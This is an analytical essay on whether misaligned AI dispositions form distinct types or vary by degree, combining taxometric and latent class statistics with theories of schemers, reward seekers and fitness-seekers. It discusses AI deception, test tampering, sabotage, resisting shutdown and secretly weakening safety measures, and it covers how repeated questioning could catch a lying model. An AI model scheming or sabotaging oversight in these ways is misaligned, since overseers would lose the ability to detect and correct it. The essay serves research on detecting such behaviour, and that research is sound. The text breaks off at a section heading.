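# Types or Degrees: Categorical and Dimensional Models of Misaligned Dispositions in AI Systems

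## What it means for misaligned behavior to come in types or in degrees

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to act against what its developers or users intend. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have deceived users, sabotaged work, cheated on tasks and resisted correction. A categorical model of misalignment sorts systems into kinds, such as those with a hidden objective and those without one. A dimensional model assumes that all systems share the same tendencies and places each system on one or more scales by how strong those tendencies are. Psychologists have faced the same choice with mental disorders for decades, and they developed many of the statistical methods for deciding between the two models.

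Suppose two models take the same hundred deception tests, and one fails 2 of them while the other fails 30. Luck cannot plausibly explain the gap. The models may differ in degree, with both having a tendency to mislead people and the second having more of it, as one person can be more impatient than another. Or they may differ in type, with the second having something the first lacks, such as a goal that it protects by lying. Both explanations fit the two failure rates, and measuring the rates more precisely would not show which is right.

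The two accounts lead to different expectations. If the models lie on one scale, the 2% model should also mislead people in situations the tests did not cover, only less often than the other model. If they are different kinds of system, the 2% model's few failures may have a different cause, and a hundred more of them would not make it the same kind of system as the other model. A model's kind also need not correspond to its score, so the model that scores 2% could be a schemer, meaning an AI that performs well in training as a means to gain power for its own goals later.

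The dispute is about misaligned dispositions. A misaligned disposition is a lasting tendency of an AI system to act against what its developers or users intend. A model may be disposed to deceive even when it has no occasion to, just as a glass is fragile even when nothing strikes it. Researchers cannot observe a disposition directly, so they infer it from indicators measured across many situations. An indicator is a single measured behavior, such as the deception rate on one test or the share of coding tasks on which a model tampers with the grading.

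When several indicators rise and fall together across models, the cause may be something unobserved, which statisticians call a latent variable. It may be a dimension, also called a factor, on which models differ by degree. Or it may consist of latent classes, which are unobserved groups whose members all have the same probability of showing any given behavior. If a class has a true deception rate of 3%, two of its members can score 2% and 5% on a test, but only by chance, so the difference doesn't help predict anything else they do.

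### Taxa and arbitrary cuts

A developer could create a group by labeling every model above 10% "deceptive" and holding those models back from release. Moving the cutoff to 12% would change which models belong to the group, even though the models themselves had not changed. Paul Meehl, the American clinical psychologist who founded this line of research, used the word "taxon" for a real class that does not depend on an arbitrary cutoff, and "complement" for everything outside it. Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, give the example that dogs and cats differ in kind, while tall and short people differ in degree. Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, raises the less obvious case of whether psychopaths form a distinct group or whether everyone has some position on one or more psychopathic traits.

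How people measure something does not determine whether it comes in types or degrees. Ruscio and Wang note that a diagnosis assumes separate groups while a severity score suggests a continuum, and that researchers often choose between them on theoretical grounds without any test. Safety evaluations likewise use both pass-or-fail verdicts and failure rates.

An arbitrary cutoff can still be useful. In *Categories or dimensions?*, a review of research on autism, attention deficit and language disorders, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) separate the practical value of a diagnosis from the claim that it marks a natural boundary. A diagnosis can determine who gets services or help at school even if the underlying traits are continuous. A developer's 10% rule could be useful in the same way, but that would not be evidence that deceptive models are a taxon.

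Much of the interest in taxa comes from what they suggest about causes. On Ruscio and Wang's account, a disorder that varies by degree may result from several influences that add up, such as genes and stressful surroundings. A disorder that comes in discrete categories requires either one specific cause that is present or absent, or an accumulation, threshold effect or interaction that puts some people in the category. In AI, differences of degree would fit many small pressures in the training data, each changing the model slightly, while discrete categories would fit a single development during training that either happens or doesn't.

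That inference needs care, because the concept of a taxon itself has no sharp boundary. Haslam (2009), in *The taxon concept is not taxonic*, responded to Grove's proposal that latent variables divide cleanly into taxonic and nontaxonic ones. Haslam argued that being a taxon is a matter of degree, because some causes do not produce either-or outcomes and some data include cases that belong to a class only partly. Haslam did not think this made it arbitrary to identify a taxon, but warned against drawing strong conclusions about causes from such a finding.

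In 2005, the psychometricians Paul De Boeck, Mark Wilson and Scott Acton proposed a more usable test, which splits the distinction into two criteria. It applies to existing groups, such as the models above and below the 10% line. The first criterion concerns differences within a group. If the groups are category-like, their members are homogeneous, so among the high scorers, a model with a 45% deception rate is no more likely to sabotage work than one with a 15% rate. If the groups are slices of a dimension, their members are heterogeneous, and the 45% model will tend to be worse on the other indicators too.

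The second criterion is whether groups differ quantitatively, as on a dimension, or qualitatively, as categories do. If low scorers lie in 4% of situations where a lie would please the user and in 1% of situations where the truth would expose the model to retraining, a group with rates of 40% and 15% has more of the same tendency, because it still lies more often in the first kind of situation. A group with rates of 2% and 60% differs qualitatively, because no increase in the low scorers' tendency would reverse the order of the two situations.

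Because the criteria are separate, they can lead to different conclusions. Two groups might each be homogeneous and yet differ from each other only in amount. De Boeck, Wilson and Acton allowed for such hybrids, and they too treated being category-like as a matter of degree.

### Why two humps do not settle the matter

Plotting the scores is not enough to tell how many kinds of model there are. If deception rates from a hundred models form two clusters with few models in between, there may still be only one kind of model, and a single cluster may contain more than one kind.

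Human height shows the problem with the second. Statistics teachers use the combined heights of men and women as their standard example of a distribution with two humps, but *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins) questions whether the example works. *How flat is a normal mixture on top?* (Cook, 2022) uses round figures for average height, 70 inches for men and 64 for women, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 3 inches in each group. Combining equal numbers of men and women gives a curve with one broad, flat top. This happens whenever two equally large, bell-shaped groups with the same spread have averages exactly two standard deviations apart. If the averages are closer, the top is rounder, and a valley appears only if they are further apart.

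If half of all models averaged a 15% deception rate and half averaged 23%, each group with a standard deviation of 5 points, a plot of the models' rates would show a single hump at 19%, even though every model belonged to one of two classes. A rare class is even harder to see. If it makes up one model in twenty, the averages must differ by about 3.6 standard deviations, or 18 points in this example, before a second hump appears. Any class of dangerous models that is both rare and only moderately different in its test scores would not be visible in such a plot.

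The choice of test questions can produce two humps in the distribution of scores even when the underlying tendency varies along a single dimension. Suppose the tendency to deceive varies evenly across models from 0 to 10, but every test question leads only models above about 5 to lie. Models at 3 will then fail almost no questions, models at 7 will fail almost all of them, and few models will score in between. A test with a wider range of temptations would flatten the humps.

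The tendency may also be unevenly distributed without forming classes. Sen (2014) simulated exam results from a single population and analyzed them with statistical models that look for hidden classes. When the underlying ability had two peaks, or was just uniform, the simplest model produced classes that did not exist. Two more flexible models were more robust.

The third source is the choice of cases. Researchers who study a rare condition often recruit patients from a clinic and healthy people elsewhere, then merge the two samples. In simulations by Toffalini and colleagues, this practice consistently produced false evidence of a taxon from purely dimensional data, because the merged samples had too few cases in the middle of the scale. The equivalent in AI research would be to pool ordinary released models with models deliberately trained to deceive. A gap between the two groups would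 show only that nobody had sampled the models in between.

For these reasons the serious methods pay less attention to the shape of any one score than to how several indicators hang together.

### Four candidate structures

A survey might measure how often each of sixty models deceives, sabotages work, and resists correction. At least four underlying structures could produce the results.

The simplest possibility is a single dimension, where all three rates rise together and one number ranks the sixty models from best to worst. A model with a 15% deception rate then falls between the 2% model and the 30% model, and its rates of sabotage and resistance should also be intermediate, apart from some noise.

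If misalignment has several dimensions, models still differ by degree, but on more than one trait. Deception might correlate with flattery and other efforts to please, while sabotage correlates with resistance to correction. Models would then show every combination of these two dimensions, including intermediate levels of each. The 2% model might be more prone to sabotage than the 30% model, so calling the 30% model "more misaligned" would be like calling one person bigger than another without saying whether this means height or weight.

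If there are discrete classes, the sixty models reduce to a few profiles. Models in one class might deceive, sabotage and resist at rates of 3%, 1% and 1%, and models in another at 30%, 20% and 25%. Within a class the three indicators are unrelated, because members differ only by chance. The 15% model must then be an unlucky member of the first class, a lucky member of the second, or evidence of a third class. The classes don't have to run from mild to severe, since one could combine very little deception with a lot of sabotage.

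In the last arrangement, members of the same class also differ in severity. With an infection, for example, a person either carries the virus or does not, and carriers' fevers range from slight to dangerous. Models with a hidden objective might likewise form a class but vary in how often they act on it, while models without one vary in ordinary carelessness. A model with a 15% deception rate could then have a hidden objective that it seldom acts on, or have none and be unusually careless, and the rate alone would not be enough to tell which. This structure is the hardest to recognize because the indicators still correlate within each class, as they would on a dimension. An analyst who assumes that they do not may mistake the mild and severe members of one class for two classes.

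### What counts as one case

All of this assumes a population of cases, and in AI research a case can be any of three things that are easily confused. It may be a released model, such as each of the systems on public sale in a given year. It may be a training run, one complete pass through a training procedure, which a laboratory can repeat with a different random seed (the number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples). Or it may be a single conversation with one finished model. Psychologists seldom face this choice because their case is nearly always a person. AI researchers have to choose a unit of analysis, and misaligned behavior may fall into types under one unit and vary by degree under another.

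Suppose a laboratory trains the same model twenty times, changing only the random seed. It then holds a thousand conversations with each resulting model, and graders score every conversation from 0 (completely honest) to 100 (deceptive throughout). Fourteen of the runs have average scores between 8 and 12, and the other six average between 55 and 62. Within each run, however, the scores vary smoothly around the average, with no separate cluster of dishonest conversations. The runs therefore seem to fall into two types, while the conversations within a run differ by degree.

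Mixing the levels leads to mistakes. If the laboratory pooled all twenty thousand conversations without recording which run each came from, it could see two humps in the distribution and wrongly conclude that conversations come in two types. The number of cases also depends on the level. A thousand conversations with one model count as a thousand cases for a question about conversations, but only one for a question about training runs.

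Released models are another distinct population, because developers choose what to release. If the laboratory discarded the six bad runs and published one of the fourteen, and other developers did the same, a survey of released models could find only smooth variation among mild cases. That result would be accurate for released models but would not show the full range of what training can produce. Released models also come in families that share data and methods, so a cluster in such a survey may only reflect which company built the models.

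The reverse of the pattern in the example is also possible. A model might lie in every conversation it takes to be unobserved and in no others, so that its conversations fall into two sharp types, while the share of conversations in which it lies changes gradually from one training run to the next. The model that failed 30% of its deception tests could be like this, lying every time in three out of ten situations and never in the rest. It could also have a 30% chance of lying in any situation. The overall rate would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require testing each situation several times and comparing the rates across situations.

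## Theoretical arguments that misaligned AIs form types, and the objections

Researchers proposed types of misaligned AI before they had data on whether such types exist. Their starting point was that a model can do well in training for several different reasons. Two models with different motives might behave identically throughout training, then very differently once their circumstances change.

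### Carlsmith's four model classes

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out a detailed list of such types while asking whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He assumes a training process that gives a model tasks, scores its performance with a number called the reward, and adjusts the model so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. An episode is the period over which this process pushes the model to earn reward, which could be one short task or months of work.

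Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A training saint has the rewarded goal, getting gold coins. A misgeneralized non-training-gamer has a different goal that earned just as much reward in training. For example, its goal might be to get any gold object, if the only gold objects in training were coins. A reward-on-the-episode seeker aims at the reward itself and collects coins only because they produce it. A schemer also aims at the reward, but as a means of gaining power later for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith calls the last two "training-gamers" because both understand the scoring process and optimize for it.

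All four models collect coins in training. If developers then put gold cupcakes within easier reach than the coins without changing the scoring, the model that pursues gold objects will collect the cupcakes and lose reward. If the models can edit their own scores, the reward seeker will do so, while the training saint has no reason to.

A reward seeker differs from a schemer mainly in how far ahead its goals extend. Carlsmith imagines a case in which AIs could not take over for at least six months. A reward seeker whose episodes are shorter than that would gain nothing by helping to prepare a takeover, and it would report other AIs' plans if doing so earned it reward. A schemer could start preparing at once. It would also hide its goals from anyone testing for them, which is one reason Carlsmith considers schemers the most worrying class.

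These look like differences of type. They are qualitative by the second criterion of De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, because a wish for gold coins does not become a wish for power, however strong it gets. But the boundary between reward seekers and schemers depends partly on episode length, which is a matter of degree. Carlsmith notes that a reward seeker with very long episodes could closely resemble a schemer, planning far ahead and hiding its goals so that humans do not shut it down before the episode ends.

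Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, divides the possibilities differently. His talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* covers only models that fully understand what developers want and perform perfectly in training. It borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values, and represents an internally aligned model. Martin Luther follows it because he values whatever the Bible turns out to say, and represents a corrigibly aligned model, whose goal is a kind of pointer to what the developers want. In *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment*, the third figure is Blaise Pascal, who represents a deceptively aligned model. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network.) Pascal argued that believing in God was a good bet, and anyone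 who accepted his reasoning could follow the Bible for the same reason, whatever else they cared about.

Hubinger's deceptively aligned model is roughly Carlsmith's schemer, specifically the kind that performs well to stop training from changing its goals. Hubinger's internally and corrigibly aligned models are both closest to Carlsmith's training saint. Carlsmith set aside the distinction between those two because he found it unclear how having a value directly differs from having a pointer to it. He also objected that Hubinger's list has no obvious place for reward seekers. Hubinger replied that a model with a pointer to human approval would be a reward seeker. Both lists sort possible motives, and neither is evidence that actual models fall into these groups.

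The Pascal example suggests why schemers might be common. Carlsmith's main argument is that if performing well in training is a useful way to gain power, a very wide range of goals would lead a model to perform well for that reason. The goals that would make a non-schemer perform well are much more specific.

One schemer might want paperclips and another its own survival, but in training both would do whatever scores well. Carlsmith points out that the content of the goal then makes no difference to behavior, so the goal might "float around" between alternatives as training continues. Schemers would therefore have similar test scores, as members of a latent class should, even though they might do very different things with power. But training saints would have scores similar to those of schemers. Hubinger stresses that during training nobody could tell a deceptively aligned model from an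 aligned one by behavior alone, so the indicators might not reveal a class of schemers even if one exists.

### Mixed motives

Carlsmith concedes that real models will plausibly combine these motives. A model could value reward partly for its own sake and partly as a step toward power, just as an employee may want a good performance review both because praise is pleasant and because the review protects their salary.

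Carlsmith still reasons about pure cases, for two reasons. First, what holds for a pure schemer should roughly hold for the scheming part of a mixed model. That part would push the model toward hiding its goals and supporting a takeover, while the reward-seeking part would push the other way.

Second, training may push models toward a single motive. As Carlsmith explains, a model that wants both reward and gold objects will lose reward whenever it goes after a gold cupcake, so training will tend to weaken its interest in gold. Training might also favor one motive over another when both lead to high reward, for example because one requires less reasoning. Carlsmith still considers models with mixed motives fairly plausible, especially if a model's goals are a tangle of habits and impulses rather than one clear aim.

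Carlsmith asks whether a mixed model is "enough of a schemer to be scary". This is a cutoff chosen for a practical purpose, like the diagnosis that decides who gets help at school. Carlsmith's probability estimate contains a similar cutoff. It gives a chance of about 25% that an advanced model will perform well "in substantial part" as a strategy for seeking power, if the model is goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and comes from standard training on long real-world tasks. A stricter or looser reading of "substantial" would change the estimate even if Carlsmith's expectations about such models stayed the same.

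### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) start from units smaller than a whole model, which they call cognitive patterns. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that affects what the AI does. Their example is a circuit that makes an AI more likely to grab trash when trash is nearby. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit.

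A pattern's influence is the degree to which it is responsible for the AI's actions. As a rough way to make this precise, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest removing the pattern and comparing the AI's behavior in a given context with and without it:

influence = KL(AI without the pattern ‖ unmodified AI)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Here it compares the probabilities of the AI's possible actions with and without the pattern, so it is zero if removing the pattern doesn't change them. A pattern "is selected" when it gains influence.

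Some patterns are motivations, which means they push the AI toward whatever actions it expects to lead to a particular outcome. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word only to predict behavior and do not claim that a network contains anything resembling a desire.

The next step is to draw a causal diagram. In a simplified case, a coding agent's reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI system that rates its work. When reward is high, training strengthens the patterns that favored the agent's actions, which gives those patterns more influence in deployment, when the AI does real work. That influence has further consequences, such as long-term power. To predict how strongly training selects for a motivation, one works out which actions the motivation would favor and how much those actions would increase its influence in deployment.

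Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible by this measure. Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment or a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers pursue a consequence of that influence, such as having more paperclips in the distant future, so they need the influence first. Kludges combine narrower motivations, such as passing the tests and pleasing the reward model, that together lead to high reward. The motivation that developers intended usually does less well if the scoring has flaws. For example, an agent that cares only about passing correct tests will earn less reward than one that also passes the erroneous ones.

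Because schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges can all earn the maximum reward, selection alone doesn't determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian reasoning, with selection as the evidence and other features of training as the prior. One reason to expect schemers is that so many long-term goals lead to scheming. Fitness-seekers can be faster because they skip the reasoning that connects a distant goal to present reward. Kludges may be faster still because they rely on habits suited to particular contexts.

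The model is ambiguous about whether misaligned AIs form types. Motivations that aim at a cause of selection differ in kind from those that aim at a consequence of it. But fitness-seekers differ in degree from the ingredients of a kludge, based on how closely their target is connected to selection. An AI may also contain many patterns at once, each with its own amount of influence, so AIs could vary continuously even if every pattern belonged to a clear type.

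Mallen and Shlegeris do give a reason to expect purer cases. When training introduces an unfamiliar kind of task, an AI made up of narrow habits has none that fits. If the AI can tell which actions would earn reward, training strengthens the general motivation to take them. General motives should displace the habits if training is varied enough, though one habit for each kind of scoring might suffice if there are only a few kinds. The framework can describe both results because its definitions let one represent any AI as a collection of context-dependent motivations. Successfully describing an AI this way is therefore no evidence that it belongs to a type.

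Motivations may also depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris report that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, schemes for values related to animal welfare in some contexts and to harmlessness in others, but rarely schemes overall. Scheming may be either present or absent in a given conversation, even though the model as a whole can only be described by how often it schemes.

In January 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divided one of the three kinds further. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization. Some fitness-seekers would want reward for the whole episode, while others would want the "return" on the current action, which is the sum of later rewards with more distant ones counting for less:

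G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after that, and γ is a discount factor. When training gives a single reward at the end of the episode, as it usually does for language models, the two kinds of fitness-seeker behave identically, so developers could not tell from a model's behavior in training which kind they had. Redwood Research describes both as idealized cases with blurry boundaries and does not expect real AIs to have such clear-cut motives.

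### Ngo's objection and the replies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, objected in early 2026 that people generally treat "schemer" as a fairly binary label, although the underlying range looks continuous. It runs from an AI that is almost entirely honest but occasionally flinches away from motives it is uncomfortable with, to one that regularly thinks about how to fool humans in order to take over the world. Ngo also doubted that a single spectrum would be enough, since there are probably several dimensions to separate.

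The AI at Ngo's second extreme deceives more often than the one at the first, knows that it is doing so, and has a much larger aim. An AI could have any of these traits without the others. For example, it could lie constantly and deliberately, but only to cover up small mistakes. In the discussion that followed, some participants denied that researchers treat the label as binary, and pointed to several overlapping taxonomies already in use.

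One reply defended a binary label on practical grounds. It argued that an AI that lies 99% of the time differs in kind from one that lies 100% of the time, because developers can catch the first by questioning it repeatedly. They can ask many copies, rephrase the question, or increase the randomness of the answers. These methods fail only if the AI lies every time.

The arithmetic partly supports this. If each answer is independent, an AI that lies 99% of the time has a 63% chance of telling the truth at least once in 100 answers and a 95% chance in 300, while an AI that always lies never will. But an AI that lies 99.99% of the time has only a 1% chance of telling the truth in 100 answers, and developers would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance. If they could ask only a few hundred questions, they probably couldn't tell it from an AI that always lies. The location of the break therefore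 depends on how many questions developers can ask.

Another participant answered that honest AIs may falsely confess to scheming, as human suspects sometimes confess to crimes under loaded questioning. A schemer that tells the truth 1% of the time may then look the same as an honest AI that falsely confesses 1% of the time, and asking more questions would not help. If the honest AI falsely confessed only 0.1% of the time, a thousand questions would produce about one confession from it and ten from the schemer, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

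Both arguments are about detection, so neither shows whether schemers are a distinct kind. A test might reliably separate two AIs even if they differ only in degree.

One participant in the discussion also objected to the behavioral selection model's definition of a schemer, which is something that seeks a consequence of being selected. The participant argued that if an AI must not care at all about such consequences to count as a non-schemer, then nearly everything is a schemer, including all humans. Alex Mallen replied that the term applies to a cognitive pattern, not to a whole AI. A scheming pattern gains influence by pursuing something it represents as a consequence of having influence. Mallen admitted to having a less satisfactory account of what it means for a pattern to represent the world in this way.

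Mallen's proposal removes the need for a 0% rule, but it also changes the unit of analysis from AIs to patterns. Each pattern either fits the definition of scheming or doesn't, but the scheming patterns in an AI can have more or less influence. If some AIs have no scheming patterns, they form one class, and the rest form another whose members vary in severity, as carriers of a virus do. If nearly all AIs have a scheming pattern with at least a little influence, scheming is a dimension along which AIs vary.

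Even then, measuring a scheming pattern's influence with a single number could be misleading, as an overall deception rate can be. The pattern might have almost no effect in ordinary conversations but control everything the AI does in a few rare ones.

### Sharp definitions, mixed motives and gaps

Two categories can be sharply defined without a gap between them in the population. Every house in the United States is either north or south of the 40th parallel, but houses do not thin out near the line. Similarly, wanting reward for its own sake can be clearly different from wanting it as a means to power, even if models combine the two in every proportion.

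A gap between types can exist only if something makes intermediate cases rare. Carlsmith's argument about training and the argument about unfamiliar tasks each include a mechanism that could do this. Redwood Research adds two more, which work in opposite directions. A schemer needs some computation to keep its behavior directed at its long-term goal and to determine when to stop seeking reward. If training never uses that computation, it may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. But if an AI with a weak long-term goal reflects on what it wants, that goal may become dominant, because wanting immediate reward gives the AI little reason to keep wanting it in the future. Together, these processes could leave few models between schemers and fitness-seekers.

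All of these mechanisms need time or strong pressure to work, and training may not provide enough of either. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Selection this weak would leave mixtures as they are.

But mixed motives don't guarantee a continuum. Every model might combine reward-seeking with some desire for power, with that desire making up 1% to 5% of the mixture in most models and 60% to 70% in the rest. The models would then fall into two groups even though all of them had mixed motives.

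Behavior can also change abruptly when motives vary smoothly. Suppose a model puts a weight w on long-term power and 1 − w on immediate reward. If it can secretly weaken a safety measure, gaining 50 units of power but losing 1 unit of reward, it will do so when w is above about 2%, since 50w must exceed 1 − w. Suppose developers then offer it 100 units of reward to misbehave openly. Misbehaving would reveal its motives to them, and it would lose 50 units of power as a result. It will refuse only if 50w exceeds 100(1 − w), which requires w to be above about 67%.

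If the weights in a population ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, these two tests would sort the models into three groups, even though the models differ along a single dimension with no gap in it. The example is artificial, but it agrees with Redwood Research's judgment that a small desire for long-term power would hardly affect how impure fitness-seekers respond to an open offer of reward, yet could lead to substantial secret sabotage. The same possibility weakens Carlsmith's first reason for studying pure cases, because a model that is 5% schemer may sabotage work as readily as a pure schemer.

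Theorists have proposed both discrete and gradual causes of misalignment, so causes alone do not settle whether misaligned AIs form types. *A misalignment taxonomy* classifies these causes rather than the kinds of agent that result, and allows several causes to operate at once. In "precocious misalignment", a model understands its situation before training has finished shaping its goals, then protects the unfinished goals from further change. A single development like this could produce a taxon. "Underfit misalignment" means that the model has not fully learned the objective even on its training tasks. A larger model or longer training should reduce it, which suggests a difference of degree.

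A model may also change type over time. Mallen argues that an AI that starts with largely benign motives can develop dangerous ones during deployment, and considers this the most plausible route to consistently adversarial AI in the near term. If so, surveys conducted before release and a few months later could assign the same model to different types.

Types may also exist in one population and not in another. Hubinger distinguishes high path dependence, where similar training runs can produce very different models, from low path dependence, where they produce essentially the same model. Carlsmith's 25% estimate is compatible with both. It could mean that a quarter of training runs would produce schemers, or that all of them would produce the same kind of model, which has a 25% chance of being a schemer. In the second case, a laboratory that repeated its training a hundred times would find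 only one type, even if another laboratory's methods reliably produced a different one. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both possible, as well as a range of intermediate cases.

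## How latent class, mixture and factor models differ, and when data cannot tell them apart

Theory allows misaligned AI systems to form types, to vary by degree, or to do both, so the choice between these structures depends on data. An analyst works out what each structure implies about several indicators together and checks which prediction is closer to the systems' observed behavior. Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis, the standard model of dimensions, in 1904, and Paul Lazarsfeld developed latent class analysis around 1950. Factor analysis assumes a smooth scale and latent class analysis assumes separate groups, but the two can imply exactly the same correlations between indicators.

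### The latent class model

A latent class model assumes that every system belongs to one of K classes, and that nobody can observe which. Class k makes up a share πₖ of the population, and each of its members shows behavior j with probability ρⱼₖ. If yⱼ is 1 when a system shows behavior j and 0 when it does not, the probability of a whole pattern of J behaviors is

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ ρⱼₖ^yⱼ (1 − ρⱼₖ)^(1 − yⱼ)

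The product gives the probability of the pattern within one class, and the sum adds these probabilities across classes, weighted by class size. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the behaviors are independent within each class, an assumption called local independence.

Suppose the behaviors are lying to users, tampering with tests, sabotaging work and resisting shutdown. A class with a base rate of 10% shows each of them with probability 0.7, and all other systems show each with probability 0.1. For a system that shows all four, Bayes' rule gives

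P(class | all four) = (0.1 × 0.7⁴) / (0.1 × 0.7⁴ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.996

A system that shows three of the four behaviors belongs to the class with probability 0.93. For a system that shows only two, the probability is 0.38, because the class is rare and many ordinary systems misbehave twice by chance. Among 1,000 systems, about 70 would show exactly two behaviors, and 26 of those would be class members. So even when the classes are real and the analyst knows every probability in the formula, more than a quarter of the class's 100 members would remain in doubt.

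In the whole population, about 5.8% of systems both lie and tamper, compared with the 2.6% expected if the two behaviors were unrelated. In the model, all of that excess comes from mixing two classes.

Local independence can fail for mundane reasons. If the tests for lying and tampering use the same coding environment, a system that misreads the environment may fail both. In the extreme case where the two results always agree, they amount to one piece of evidence. A system that shows only those two behaviors then has about an 8% probability of belonging to the class, rather than the 38% implied by local independence.

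### Models for scores and for dimensions

Many indicators are rates or ratings, not yes-or-no results. For these the usual categorical model is a Gaussian mixture, in which the scores in each class follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution:

f(y) = Σₖ πₖ N(y; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here y is a system's list of scores, μₖ is the list of average scores in class k, and the matrix Σₖ holds the variances and covariances within that class. A covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together. In the latent profile model, scores within a class do not covary, so local independence holds. All of these are mixture models, which describe the data as coming from several subpopulations in unknown proportions.

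The one-factor model replaces the classes with a scale:

yⱼ = νⱼ + λⱼη + εⱼ

A system's position on the scale is η. By convention η has mean 0 and variance 1, and analysts usually assume it is normally distributed. The average score on indicator j is νⱼ, and the loading λⱼ is how much the score rises when η rises by one unit. The residual εⱼ is the part of the score that the factor doesn't explain. Residuals are unrelated to each other, so local independence also holds here among systems at the same point on the scale. The two models therefore differ only in the unobserved variable, which takes K separate values in the class model and a continuous range in the factor model.

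For yes-or-no behaviors on a scale, the standard choice is the two-parameter item response model:

P(yⱼ = 1 | θ) = exp(αⱼ(θ − βⱼ)) / (1 + exp(αⱼ(θ − βⱼ)))

The system's position is now θ. The location βⱼ is the position at which behavior j has a probability of one half, and the discrimination αⱼ sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. If lying has α = 2 and β = 1, systems at 0, 1 and 2 lie with probabilities of 12%, 50% and 88%. If sabotage has the same discrimination but a location of 3, a system at 2 commits it only 12% of the time. If α for lying were 10, the probability of lying would rise from under 1% at θ = 0.5 to over 99% at θ = 1.5, so lying would look all-or-nothing even though θ varied smoothly.

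Hidegkuti and De Boeck, in *A comparison of two approaches to investigate the categorical vs. dimensional nature*, use a version of this formula to define the two criteria of De Boeck, Wilson and Acton precisely. Two groups differ only in quantity if they have the same locations and discriminations but different average θ. They differ in quality if the locations follow a different pattern, or if the discriminations change, because a behavior that tracks severity in one group may then be unrelated to it in the other. A group is homogeneous if θ does not vary within it, and the formula then reduces to a latent class model. Analysts fit a series of such models and compare them, but Hidegkuti and De Boeck warn that the conclusion may depend on which type of model the analysts start from.

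### Fitting the models and counting the classes

Analysts usually fit all of these models by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. For class models, the common procedure starts with a guess at these values and uses Bayes' rule to compute each case's probability of belonging to each class. It then recalculates the class sizes and averages from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing. A bad first guess can lead to a poor solution. Lubke and Neale therefore started every fit in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors* (2006) from 50 random sets of values, ran 10 steps from each, and continued only with the best 10.

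The number of classes is harder to settle, because adding a class never lowers the maximum likelihood. The most common remedy is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 ln L + m ln n

L is the maximum likelihood, m is the number of free parameters and n is the number of cases. Lower values are better, and each extra parameter adds a penalty of ln n.

Lubke and Neale simulated 100 data sets, each with 200 cases and ten indicators, from a single continuous factor with no classes. A two-class model had 41 parameters and an average BIC of 5,600. A three-class model had 62 parameters, which raised the penalty by 111 points, but it lowered −2 ln L by 329, so its BIC was 5,383. A researcher who considered only class models would have reported three classes. Lubke and Neale checked the results for warning signs, such as extremely small classes, and found none. The one-factor model had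 only 30 parameters and a lower BIC of 5,050.

The other approach is to test K − 1 classes against K. The ordinary likelihood ratio test does not work here because, as Muthén explains in *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, the smaller model sets the size of one class to zero. Zero is at the edge of the possible range, so the test statistic no longer follows its textbook distribution. The bootstrap likelihood ratio test estimates the distribution by simulation instead. The analyst generates many data sets from the fitted model with K − 1 classes, fits both models to each, and records how much the extra class improves the likelihood. If only 1% of the simulated improvements are as large as the improvement in the real data, K − 1 classes are probably not enough. Another version, published by Lo, Mendell and Rubin in 2001, uses a mathematically derived distribution.

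Both tests assume that scores within each class are normally distributed. If they are not, either test will tend to reject the smaller, one-class model even when there is only one class.

### Why two classes look like one factor

Let c be 1 for members of a class with base rate p and 0 for everyone else. On each indicator, members score higher on average by some amount, and d is the list of those differences. A system's scores are then

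y = μ + dc + e

where μ is the list of averages outside the class and e is variation that is unrelated across indicators. The variance of c is p(1 − p), so the covariance matrix of the scores is

Cov(y) = p(1 − p)dd′ + Θ

The entry of dd′ for indicators i and j is dᵢdⱼ, and Θ is a diagonal matrix of within-class variances. For a one-factor model, the same calculation gives

Cov(y) = λλ′ + Θ

The two covariance matrices are identical when λ = √(p(1 − p)) d, so for any two-class model there is a one-factor model with the same covariances.

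Suppose 20% of systems belong to a class whose members score 2 units higher on every indicator, and the variance within each class is 1. Every covariance is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 0.64, and every variance is 1.64. A factor with loadings of 0.8 and residual variances of 1 gives the same values, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A class that contains half of all systems and scores 1.6 units higher also gives the same values. The covariances therefore cannot show whether there is a class or, if there is one, how common it is.

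The averages of two classes lie on a line, those of three lie on a plane, and in general K classes produce the same covariances as K − 1 factors. Lubke and Neale note that a factor analysis of a population with six classes will probably yield five factors that fit well. Since factor analysis is more popular, they suspect that researchers mistake classes for factors more often than the reverse.

Muthén sees no problem in the equivalence, because factor analysis identifies the underlying dimensions and latent profile analysis sorts individuals into clusters, which makes them complementary ways of looking at "the same reality". That is reasonable if the aim is to describe a set of correlations, but the two structures still lead to different expectations about systems that nobody has measured yet.

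### Looking beyond the covariances

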